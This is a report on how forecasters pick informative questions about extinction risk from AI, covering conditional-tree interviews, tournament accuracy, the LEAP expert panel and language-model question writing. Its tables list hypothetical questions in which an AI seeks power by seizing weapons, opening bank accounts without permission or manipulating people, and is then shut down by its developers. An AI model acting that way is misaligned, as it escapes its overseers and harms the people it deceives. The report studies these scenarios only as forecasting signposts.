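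A benchmark is more useful if someone has already worked out what a high score would imply. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters considered several hypothetical results from tests of AI's ability to do AI research. They forecast how much AI progress would speed up and how society would change after each result.

The question of whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would double every two years until 2030 scored 1.68% with superforecasters and 0.64% with experts. Revenue is harder to inflate than a test score because customers have to pay. Companies already pursue revenue, so making it a signpost would probably change their behaviour very little. But they can earn more by raising prices, without making their models more capable. Revenue figures are at least timely. According to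 Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

A harmful incident is the least likely of the three to become a company's goal, and it may be closely linked to the target. The superforecasters' highest-scoring question for 2030 was whether AI systems would prevent many people from accessing their money or the internet, voting, moving freely, or getting certain housing and jobs. It scored 3.55%, mostly because of one forecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That forecaster's score was 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%.

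Incidents may also come too late to serve as early signposts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters judged that AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050, which leaves a lot of time for harm before the question resolves. Companies also have reasons to conceal incidents, so a "no" resolution might not be reassuring.

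Question writers can sometimes ask about the conditions for harm instead. The 2030 question that superforecasters most consistently found informative was whether experts would judge that pathogens able to cause extinction were possible and would soon be practical to make at fairly low cost. This question can resolve yes without any deaths. It scored 1.37% among superforecasters but only 0.18% among the concerned experts, so it would be a poor signpost for the concerned experts.

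### What an earlier date costs

Concerned experts in the conditional trees study expected to learn much less from early questions than from late ones. Questions resolving in 2050 or 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum information value, compared with 0.63% for questions resolving in 2030 (p = .043). The experts thought a yes answer was about equally likely in both groups (44% and 42%). But a yes to a later question would multiply their forecast of extinction by 1.8 on average, compared with 1.2 for a 2030 question.

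McCaslin and colleagues found that this difference did not depend on any single question or respondent. However, only four to six experts answered each question, and two of the five later questions accounted for most of the average. One asked whether the world would still have no aligned human-level AI by 2070 (14.7%), and the other asked about high investment in AI combined with poor prospects for safety (10.2%). The other three averaged about 1.5%. The superforecasters' averages were 1.5% for later questions and 1.2% for 2030 questions, too close to suggest a real difference.

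Early questions can be weak because a lot can happen between the signpost and the target. Suppose the target has a 10% chance, which would rise to 18% if a particular event happens in 2050 and fall to 2% if it does not. The 2050 event has even odds. A signpost in 2030, also with even odds, would move the chance of the 2050 event to 75% or 25%. If the signpost affects the target only through the 2050 event, its answer would move the target's chance to 14% or 6%. The 2030 answer would remove 19% of the uncertainty about the 2050 event but only 2.8% of the uncertainty about the target, compared with 12.4% for the 2050 answer.

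An organiser can choose 2030 questions that help predict what will happen by 2050, and 2050 questions that help predict the target. McCaslin and colleagues did something similar in their interviews, where most experts described increasingly strong signs of danger at three dates. These were initially 2030, 2050 and 2070, but the researchers soon let people choose their own years because the fixed dates did not suit experts who expected rapid AI progress. A signpost in 2070 is of little use to someone who thinks the decisive events will come in the 2030s, even if it would be very informative.

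### The 2022 tournament and its first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether early questions could help settle disputes about distant risks. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. They debated for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

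The organisers hoped that scoring forecasts would help where debate had failed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the 2025 accuracy check on the 38 resolved questions. Forecasters had greatly underestimated AI progress, giving low probabilities to the outcomes that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
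| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

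Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. More contested questions might have separated skilled forecasters from these methods more clearly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

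The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their forecasts of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others, so the accuracy scores were little help in deciding whose view of 2100 to believe.

A weak relationship could still exist, because scores on 38 questions contain a lot of luck. Suppose the true correlation between skill and a view about 2100 is 0.2, but only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects skill. The expected correlation between scores and that view is then 0.2 × √0.25, or 0.1, which would be easy to miss in a sample of 169 people. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

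Forecasting skill may also depend on the subject. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with good records on AI predicted its technical progress well but did worse on politics and culture. If those fields increasingly determine what happens with AI, a record of forecasting benchmarks will become a weaker guide.

The early answers are still useful evidence about AI itself. A forecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold should ask what else they have underestimated, even if their score does not show whether they are right about extinction.

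### A panel that keeps asking

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, which has repeatedly surveyed experts about AI since June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the surveys. The organisers plan to continue for three years, which gives them time to see whether people change their long-range forecasts as the answers to earlier questions become known.

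Each monthly survey, or wave, has a theme. The first three covered AI progress in general, AI in science, and AI's adoption and social effects. For the fourth, the organisers wrote questions about whether AI could speed up AI research and cause an explosion in capabilities. This is a sensible way to find signposts, because forecasters who disagree about whether this will happen should also disagree about its near-term signs. In the ninth wave, the organisers asked about major harms under different scenarios for AI progress. The answers can help show how much extra risk forecasters attach to rapid progress.

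LEAP often asks about the same quantity at several dates, such as 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert expected AI to use 7% of American electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040. Once the 2030 figure is known, the organisers can score the 2030 forecasts and see whether the same experts revise their 2040 forecasts.

On questions about quantities, panelists give a median and a range, so the organisers can separate each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. Experts' own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the total variation in forecasts, and disagreement accounts for 51%. The split would be even if, for example, half the experts expected AI to assist with 10% of work hours, half expected 26%, and each forecast had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The variance within each forecast would be 64. The two central forecasts would each be 8 points from their average of 18%,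 so the variance between experts would also be 64.

Half of the variation is between the experts' forecasts, so early answers have a good chance of showing that some experts understood the situation better than others. If nearly all the variation were within forecasts, the experts would share much the same view and would all be waiting for the same news.

### A Millennium Prize Problem solved early

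The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts surveyed between 18 August and 15 September 2025 estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. The median estimate was 60%, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and a quarter below 30%.

LEAP's question was answered within a year. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem* covers the dispute over credit, but this dispute does not affect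 the answer to LEAP's question, which required only substantial help from AI.

A similar Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), will take longer to resolve. It requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. Those rules make the answer harder to dispute, but the signpost could come months or years after the event it was supposed to signal. Before the proof, the median forecast was December 2035, though only 17 people had taken part.

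The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance by 2040 and will get a respectable Brier score of 0.16, which does not reflect how early the proof came. Spread evenly over the years, that forecast implies about a 6% chance in any one year. This fits other forecasts from the time. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters gave only a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem that year. Todd, a LEAP member, had given 7% by December 2027, which scores 0.86. Asking about an early deadline as well as a distant one would have shown much more clearly how surprised forecasters should be.

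Solving the problems had also become a goal for one developer, OpenAI. Its account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, says the company heard rumours on 1 September that two of the problems had been solved, and then set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem. Days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration against the AI companies' approach. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, summarises their objection as a conflict between pursuing benchmarks and the goals of mathematics.

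A milestone that a company pursues this directly might have revealed little about AI's wider usefulness in mathematics, but Todd reports that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

LEAP does not yet show whether the proof changed its panelists' longer-range forecasts. The organisers had repeated one question about 2040 a few months earlier, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It asked how important AI would be on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the average forecast had risen in nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About three-quarters of the matched participants had changed their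 forecasts by no more than one level.

These changes were modest after a period in which AI had beaten many forecasts. Forecasters may have been too slow to revise, or they may reasonably have thought that test scores are weak evidence of AI's effects on society in 2040. The tenth wave, on AI's possible benefits, also came before the September proof. To judge whether a later revision was too small, the organisers would need to know how panelists had expected, beforehand, to change their views about 2040 if AI solved a Millennium problem early.

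### Substitutes for waiting

Organisers who can't wait for an outcome can score forecasters against other people's judgments. One method, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting another group's forecast of the same event. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if a team expects the others to aim for accuracy, its best strategy is to do the same.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions that would resolve. They randomly assigned some forecasters to predict other people's forecasts and others to predict the outcomes under a proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. This is good evidence that the method can work, but nobody can yet check forecasts for 2100 in the same way.

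Reciprocal scoring can also penalise someone who knows more than the group. Suppose a forecaster has good evidence that a risk is 5% but expects the other group to say 1%. They expect to score best by reporting 1%, so the organiser never learns about the evidence. Discussion beforehand could spread the evidence, but four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament left both sides' forecasts roughly unchanged.

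The organiser's choice of group also matters. Experts in the conditional trees study thought extinction far more likely than superforecasters did, so a forecaster seeking the best reciprocal score would give a much higher probability if scored against the experts than against the superforecasters.

Another substitute is to ask what a panel will decide in the future. LEAP asked for the probability that more than half its panelists would agree, before 2100, that human-level AI exists. The median expert said 80%. This question can resolve without a perfect test for human-level AI, but the panel might be wrong, so a forecast of its verdict may differ from a forecast of the technology.

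Another LEAP question led to a dispute over what its forecasts meant. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030. But the organisers' report originally said that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. After Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, the blogger titotal explained that the report had mixed up three questions: how likely rapid progress is, how likely it is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will choose it.

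The chance that progress will be rapid can differ from the chance that a panel will judge it rapid. In one of titotal's examples, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% likely if it is not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is therefore 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%, well above the expert's forecast of rapid progress.

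When the question asks what share of the panel will choose an answer, the best forecast depends on the scoring rule. Suppose 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 20% would choose it otherwise. Under squared error, which LEAP used, the best forecast is again 36%. Under absolute error it would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares. Few people would work this out during a survey, especially when the question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages. One superforecaster admitted misreading it.

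LEAP's organisers corrected the report but defended asking experts to predict the panel's view. They wanted a question they could score, and experts in 2030 might disagree about which scenario had happened. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, said that even a stubborn expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make a useful prediction about their peers. He added that several other pieces of evidence supported the report's main findings. titotal accepted this, but replied that the question was one of only a few in the report about AI progress in general, and that nobody could now be sure what the 23% meant.

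Bouchard separately objected that even the slow scenario had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030, while the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. An expert who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had no suitable option, and the wording may have made rapid progress seem closer.

titotal suggested asking experts directly for the probability of each scenario, then asking which one the panel would most often choose, or how many panelists would agree if progress really were rapid. Organisers could score the questions about the panel in 2030. They could not score the direct question in the same way, but it would show what each expert believed.

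## A test of expert interviews as a source of questions

A measure such as information value can rank existing questions but can't produce good new ones. In the conditional trees study, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published in August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues tested whether structured interviews with experts could produce good questions. They began in May 2022, so their study was probably the earliest attempt to measure how informative AI forecasting questions are, although the FRI project with sceptics and concerned participants reported its results first.

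### How a conditional tree works

A conditional tree is a diagram of events that would change a forecast. Each point is a possible event, and each line shows how much more or less likely the next event becomes if the first one happens. In an invented medical example from McCaslin and colleagues, the question is whether someone catches a disease. Learning that the person is vaccinated halves the probability, and then learning that they have been exposed multiplies it by 3.5. A forecast of 10% would fall to 5% and then rise to 17.5%.

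Conditional trees are a simplified form of Bayesian network. Full Bayesian networks can be hard to build, but experts learned the basics of conditional trees in about ten minutes. In the study, the target at the end of every tree was human extinction from AI by 2100, and the earlier points were warning signs that an expert might see before then.

### From an interview to a written question

Three members of the team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They found the experts through their funder and their own contacts, and most of the experts had worked directly on AI safety or governance. Only one expert put the risk of extinction below 1%. The team added the superforecasters, who all put it below 10%, to get some less worried views. The team offered each interviewee $1,000 if a question from their interview turned out to be among the most valuable.

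The interviewer first asked for a forecast of the target and for the main forces behind it. The expert then spent five to ten minutes suggesting events that could happen by an early date, were at least 10% likely, and would raise the forecast a lot. The expert picked the best event or combined several, and added detail. They then gave a new forecast of extinction, assuming the event had happened. The interviewer drew the result on a shared screen and repeated the process for two later dates. If an expert's forecast was already very high, the interviewer sometimes asked for reassuring events instead.

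A separate team drafted several versions of each question, so the experts did not have to write resolution rules. The team considered how each version might resolve yes or no for the wrong reason, how easily someone could check the answer, and how much forecasters would have to read. It also moved thresholds or removed conditions when an answer looked too certain. The team ended up with 75 questions.

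The writers could lose part of an expert's idea when turning it into a question. One expert imagined AI locking many people out of control over their own lives in some administrative domain, followed by an inadequate response. The finished question, on "administrative disempowerment", resolves yes if any one of five tests is met by 2030. One test is met if AI systems keep at least 1% of a country's population from some of their money for a year. Another is met if they stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The others cover travel, internet access, and housing or jobs. None of the tests requires an inadequate response, so an automated fraud filter that froze enough bank accounts for a year could produce a yes even if the government then fixed the problem.

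When the question later appeared on Manifold as *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, a user objected that the criteria were far from what most people would understand by the phrase, which the user thought sounded more like AI taking over a national government.

Another question was whether, by 2070, there would be no AI system that was both highly capable and aligned (having safe aims). On average, a yes would lead the experts to raise their forecast of extinction and the superforecasters to lower theirs by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took a yes as a sign that nobody had built such capable AI at all. The rules allow a yes whether highly capable AI is unaligned or doesn't exist, so the same answer could mean that AI was dangerous or that its development had stalled.

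### Screening and scoring

A forecaster who spent 20 minutes on each of the 75 questions would need 25 hours, so the team first asked eight sceptical superforecasters for quick forecasts, at about a minute a question. Five of the team's colleagues and collaborators, who knew the views of worried experts well, stood in for those experts and ranked the questions.

The team chose 11 interview questions from this screening and added two popular questions from forecasting platforms. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question, giving the probability of a yes and their forecast of extinction if the answer was yes. The researchers used these forecasts to calculate each question's information value and its share of the maximum. In a later survey, seven of the eight superforecasters rated another eight platform questions and two interview questions that the team had dropped at screening.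 The full comparison therefore covered 13 interview questions and 10 platform questions.

The platform questions came from a pool of 265, almost all from Metaculus and Manifold. The team mainly chose those with the most users, limited how many came from well-known authors, and left out any directly about AI causing extinction.

Eleven worried experts completed a separate survey. They had less time, so each answered three or six randomly chosen questions from the 13 in the main survey, and only four to six experts rated each question.

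### What the ratings showed

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher with the superforecasters than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by about 2030, the average interview question was nine times as informative as the average platform question (p = .025). Among questions resolving later, it was eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

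The table gives the average share of maximum for the five best interview questions, three platform questions, and two other interview questions. The team drew those two at random from the ones that both the superforecasters and the stand-ins had ranked low.

| Question | Origin | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response fails, by 2050 | Interview | 6.34% | Not asked |
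| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | Interview | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | Interview | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to disable an AI that seeks power, by 2050 | Interview | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible, by 2030 | Interview | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| OpenAI says it has solved superintelligence alignment, by mid-2027 | Platform | 0.28% | Not asked |
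| AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet, by 2030 | Platform | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI outscores graduate students in an exam set by experts, by 2040 | Platform | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| Charity, honest government or democracy declines sharply, by 2050 | Interview, random | 0.26% | 0.25% |
| AI systems buy goods and services on a large scale, by 2030 | Interview, random | 0.02% | 0.98% |

The question about a million deaths resolves yes only if the deaths occur within a single year and a panel finds that no human in charge intended them. Within two years, a panel must also judge that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar disaster over the next three years by less than 10%. On average, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of meeting all these conditions.

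The conditions in the power-seeking question are much easier to meet. The AI must have cost at least $5 million to develop, and its developers must try to disable or destroy it after it does at least one thing on a list. The list includes seizing weapons, but also opening a bank account without permission or trying to manipulate people into acting for it. The superforecasters gave this a 38% chance on average. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the ratings, this question outscored other questions more consistently than the million-deaths question did.

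Two of the platform questions scored 0.00% after rounding: whether AI would make a full-length film from a written request, and whether a language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess. Both attracted many users, but the superforecasters did not expect to learn anything about extinction from either answer.

Even the better questions removed little uncertainty. The interview questions for 2030 averaged about 1.2% of the maximum, so a superforecaster who learned the answer to one could expect to keep nearly 99% of their uncertainty about extinction. "Nine times as informative" means an increase from about 0.12% to about 1.2%.

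Several answers together would change forecasts more than one alone. Seven superforecasters gave forecasts for every combination of answers to four of the best questions, which covered deaths, power-seeking, disempowerment and pathogens. Their average forecast of extinction started at 0.94%. It would be 10.7 times as high if all four questions resolved yes, and 0.3 times as high if all four resolved no. One person's forecast of 4.2% made up nearly two-thirds of the starting average, so these figures mostly reflect that person's beliefs.

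### Were the interviews responsible?

The interview questions had an advantage over most of the platform questions. Of the 13 interview questions, five were included at least partly because of the superforecasters' own one-minute scores, and the stand-ins chose four more. Two were picked at random, and the team had dropped the other two before bringing them back. One of those two, the million-deaths question, had already averaged 6.82% in the one-minute round, so a high score from largely the same people two months or more later was to be expected.

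The team chose the platform questions for their popularity and did not search the other 255 for informative ones. The fairest test of interviewing would compare random samples from both pools, or put both pools through the same screening. The two random interview questions averaged 0.14%, almost the same as the ten platform questions at 0.12%. Two questions are far too few to show that the pools were equally good, especially as both questions came from the bottom half. But they show that interviewing an expert doesn't guarantee a more informative question.

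How much the screening helped depends on how well the quick scores predicted the careful ones. For questions resolving in 2050 or 2070, the correlation between the two was 0.99, largely because of the million-deaths question. For 2030 questions, it was only 0.03, so the screening would not have given the selected questions much of an advantage. This objection is therefore weaker for 2030, the only period with a statistically significant result.

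A correlation near zero also means that the same people gave very different answers about the same 2030 questions. The revenue question scored zero on every superforecaster's quick forecasts, yet it came second for 2030 when they took longer. The person who gave administrative disempowerment 25% of the maximum in the main survey had given it 1.8% in the quick one. That person's score for the pathogen question fell from 43% to 1.2%, although the writers had changed its wording in between. More thought may have improved the later scores, but nobody has asked the forecasters to repeat the 20-minute exercise, so we don't know how stable the quick scores are.

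### A few ratings and very small probabilities

The 25% rating for administrative disempowerment depends on one person's guess that the event would raise the risk of extinction to 10%. If that forecaster had said 2%, their score would have been 2.7%, and the question's average would have fallen from 3.55% to about 0.8%. Few people can tell whether an event they have never seen should raise a risk to 2% or 10%. Because the superforecasters' average forecast of extinction was only about 0.25%, many of their scores depended on judgments this fine.

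McCaslin and colleagues kept the extreme ratings because one unusual person in a group of eight might represent a real faction in a larger population. The interview questions' advantage for 2030 doesn't depend on that choice. Without the 25% rating, they would still average about 0.8%, more than six times the platform questions' score. For later dates, one forecaster was also mainly responsible for the million-deaths question's high score. Without that question, the remaining interview questions average about 0.6%, between four and five times the platform average.

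The ranking of the interview questions is much less certain. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, no two of them had significantly different averages. An organiser could reasonably use the study as evidence for looking beyond popular questions, but not as evidence that the disempowerment question is better than the pathogen question.

### What the experts preferred

The nine-fold difference comes entirely from the sceptical superforecasters' ratings. Their scepticism made the test harder in one way, because most of the questions came from experts who were far more worried than the raters. But the raters had also recently taken part in the FRI project with concerned participants, so they knew the worried experts' arguments much better than most forecasters would.

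The experts rated only two platform questions, the Turing test bet and the exam question. The Turing test bet came last among their 2030 questions, but the exam question scored 4.19%, the third-highest score among all 13 questions. That is not far below the 5.9% average for the interview questions resolving in 2050 or 2070, so the experts' ratings give little support to the eleven-fold figure.

The results also cast doubt on the screening. The question about AI systems buying goods was one of the random picks from the low scorers, yet it came second among the experts' 2030 questions. The stand-ins' favourites for 2030 tended to score worse with the real experts. McCaslin and colleagues conclude that many of the 2030 questions they discarded might have done better with these experts than the ones they kept. In a repeat of the study, it would be better to get quick ratings from a few real experts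 than to have colleagues guess what experts think.

On average, the experts said that administrative disempowerment would nearly double their forecast of extinction. Will Aldred, a reader of the study's summary, questioned this because an early disaster might instead lead governments and companies to take the danger seriously, which would lower the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that very few experts had rated the question, and that those who did may have thought this kind of harm would not provoke a useful response or would be hard to recover from. It added that the concerned participants in its other project, many of whom also took part in this one, had expected the risk to fall after disasters that killed many people.

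No one will know whether the raters predicted their own reactions correctly until the indicators resolve and somebody asks them again. Between the main survey in July 2023 and the survey on combined answers, which began in February 2024, one superforecaster's forecast of extinction rose from 0.1% to 0.4% and another's from 1% to 4.2%, even though no indicator had resolved. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the news in those months or the work of thinking through the scenarios may have caused the increases. Both forecasts roughly quadrupled, a bigger change than these forecasters, on average, expected from a yes to most of the single questions. If forecasts shift like this again before 2030, it will be hard to tell how much of any later change is due to an indicator's answer.

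### Cost and the pull towards drama

McCaslin and colleagues say the method's main drawback is the labour it requires. They conducted the interviews, wrote the questions and collected most of the forecasts between May 2022 and October 2023. They recommend the full process only for important subjects with plenty of money for research. For other subjects, researchers could hold shorter interviews, write one or two questions from each, and use language models or a paid crowd for some of the writing and screening.

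Experts were happy to talk for an hour but much less keen to rate questions afterwards. To rate a question, they must read detailed rules, look up how often similar events have happened and give two probabilities, and few experts have practice at doing this quickly. An organiser with a limited budget for experts' time should probably use it for interviews and have trained forecasters do most of the rating. However, the scores will then reflect the forecasters' beliefs, which differed greatly from the experts' in this study.

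The interviews also tended to produce dramatic, unlikely events when more likely, less dramatic ones might have been more informative. McCaslin and colleagues think their technique may have encouraged this. Interviewers asked how far an event would move the expert's forecast but not how likely the event was. Without that probability, nobody could calculate the event's information value during the interview, and the most alarming idea would look best.

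An interviewer with a calculator could help by showing experts the information value of each candidate event before they choose. For an expert who gives extinction a 10% chance, an event with a 10% chance of happening that would raise the forecast to 20% has an information value of about 0.007 bits. An event with a 40% chance that would raise the forecast only to 16% has a value of about 0.019 bits, more than two and a half times as much. The team's published sample script for other researchers now includes the missing question. The team also suggests trying a minimum probability higher than 10%, or starting with the latest date and working backwards.

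Many experts said the interview format made them think in new ways, and the drawing of the tree helped them follow what they were building. Others, mostly older professors, would not keep to the format, and the writers sometimes could not turn their answers into questions.

### What happened to the questions

Nobody appears to have published a replication or used the full method in another field. The Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional trees on the results of baseball games, which resolve quickly enough to show whether people change their forecasts as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues mention that experiment only as material for future work. In the later essay on conditional forecasts, Molly proposes building on the Institute's measure of information value to find out what experts believe, but does not test the interviews.

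In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues put the extinction question and four of their most informative indicators on Metaculus, along with conditional questions linking each indicator to extinction. They suspected that complex, technical questions would be less fun and attract fewer people, and the early numbers fit that suspicion. The extinction question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024), had 76 forecasters by October 2025, while *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), posted three weeks earlier, had 142.

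The indicators attracted even fewer forecasters. By November 2025, Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years?* (2024) had 29 forecasters and no comments. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had 16 forecasters and a forecast of 7.9%. Three of the popular Metaculus questions in the study's comparison had between 263 and 424 forecasters when the team selected them, though some of that difference arises because the team chose them for their popularity.

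The million-deaths question also changed when it moved to the platform. The superforecasters had forecast the chance that AI would both kill a million people and meet a failed response. The title of Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) makes the deaths a condition, so forecasters estimate only whether governments would respond too weakly. By October 2025 the forecast was 80%. It can't be compared with the superforecasters' 6% because it leaves out the most uncertain part, whether the deaths will happen.

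Manifold's forecasts are inconsistent with each other. The market that links the indicators to extinction, *Conditional on the following events*, appeared to have only two traders in May 2026. It put extinction at 34% if administrative disempowerment happens and 8% if it does not. Manifold had given disempowerment a 34% chance, which implies about a 17% chance of extinction overall. The same market put extinction at 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking AI and 13% if they do not. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* gave a shutdown a 66% chance, which implies a 34% chance of extinction, twice as high. The prices come from different months in 2025 and 2026, which may explain some of the gap, but there were also too few traders to reliably correct inconsistencies. These prices can't show whether a larger group would agree with the superforecasters about which questions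 are informative.

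## Language models as writers of forecasting questions

McCaslin and colleagues found that interviewing experts can produce informative questions but is slow and expensive. Language models can draft thousands of questions in less than a week. Researchers have tested whether those questions have clear answers and, more recently, whether the answers would change forecasts on a larger question.

### When forecasts become cheap

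Accurate forecasts used to be scarce. According to Alexander, people could hire a team of superforecasters, which costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, or look at markets and platforms that cover only a small sample of general-interest questions. An AI forecaster will attempt any question a user types in.

AI forecasters have also become about as accurate as the best people. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reported that in September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that on a separate set of questions from that summer, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which luck could easily explain (p = 0.935). The four best individual forecasters were all professionals, however.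 In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

Other comparisons have had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* covers a test that compares the two directly. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that he now thinks the best language models are close to the best people on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they could not compete.

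Choosing questions well still matters when forecasts take little effort to produce. A bad question also wastes less effort then, but people have no more time to read forecasts than before. Suppose an official can read ten forecasts a week, and an AI system supplies ten thousand, of which 1% would be useful to that official. If the official reads ten at random, they will see a useful one in only about one week in ten. More accurate forecasting would not help, because most of the forecasts would still be about events irrelevant to the official.

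### Faults in unchecked drafts

Ryan Adler leads the team that writes questions for Good Judgment, a forecasting company. In late 2025, Adler and a colleague gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok a detailed prompt asking for forecasting questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions* (Adler, 2025) reports different faults in each model's drafts.

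Gemini and Claude wrote questions that nobody could have resolved reliably. Gemini's questions depended on someone knowing exact casualty numbers and locations to the nearest kilometre. They also named sources for the answer in ways that could conflict. Claude set a threshold of 50% for American and European sanctions but gave no way to measure sanctions as a percentage.

ChatGPT's questions were often about action by the United Nations, where Russia can veto Security Council resolutions. Even with clear rules for settling them, such questions could be nearly useless because almost everyone would expect the answer to be no. Grok's questions often could not be settled until long after the fighting ended, which would be too late for policymakers.

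Adler concluded that the leading models had a very long way to go. This was one professional's judgment of four sets of drafts, and Adler did not count the faults or compare the drafts with first drafts by people. Adler also admitted a personal interest in whether AI could do the job, and expected the models to improve. Still, the examples show which faults a question writer should look for. Some of these faults are easy to catch with a second check, which the best-documented automated system uses.

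### A pipeline of writers and checkers

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch built a system in which language models write questions and other language models reject most of them. They reasoned that checking a question is much easier than writing a good one. The system uses agents, which are models that can search the web and take several steps before answering.

The process starts with a piece of text, which the researchers call a seed. They used 2,500 seeds, mostly news articles, plus 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies. Without a seed, the models tended to repeat themselves or produce subjects too broad for a precise question.

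An agent reads each seed, researches the subject and proposes one to seven rough questions. In earlier trials without web research, models asked whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025, although the launch had already been postponed to 2026, and invented sources for the answers. A second agent turns each rough question into a full one with exact rules. The two agents produced 14,073 drafts between 27 September and 2 October 2025.

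Four more agents check each draft. One judges whether better research and judgment should lead to a better forecast, and another judges whether the rules are unambiguous. Both must give the draft the top rating, "great". A third must be very certain that an AI agent will be able to find the answer. The fourth makes a quick forecast to identify trivial questions. Bosse and colleagues had planned to drop any draft with a forecast below 2% or above 98%, but kept these drafts because there were so few. After the system removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one draft in nine.

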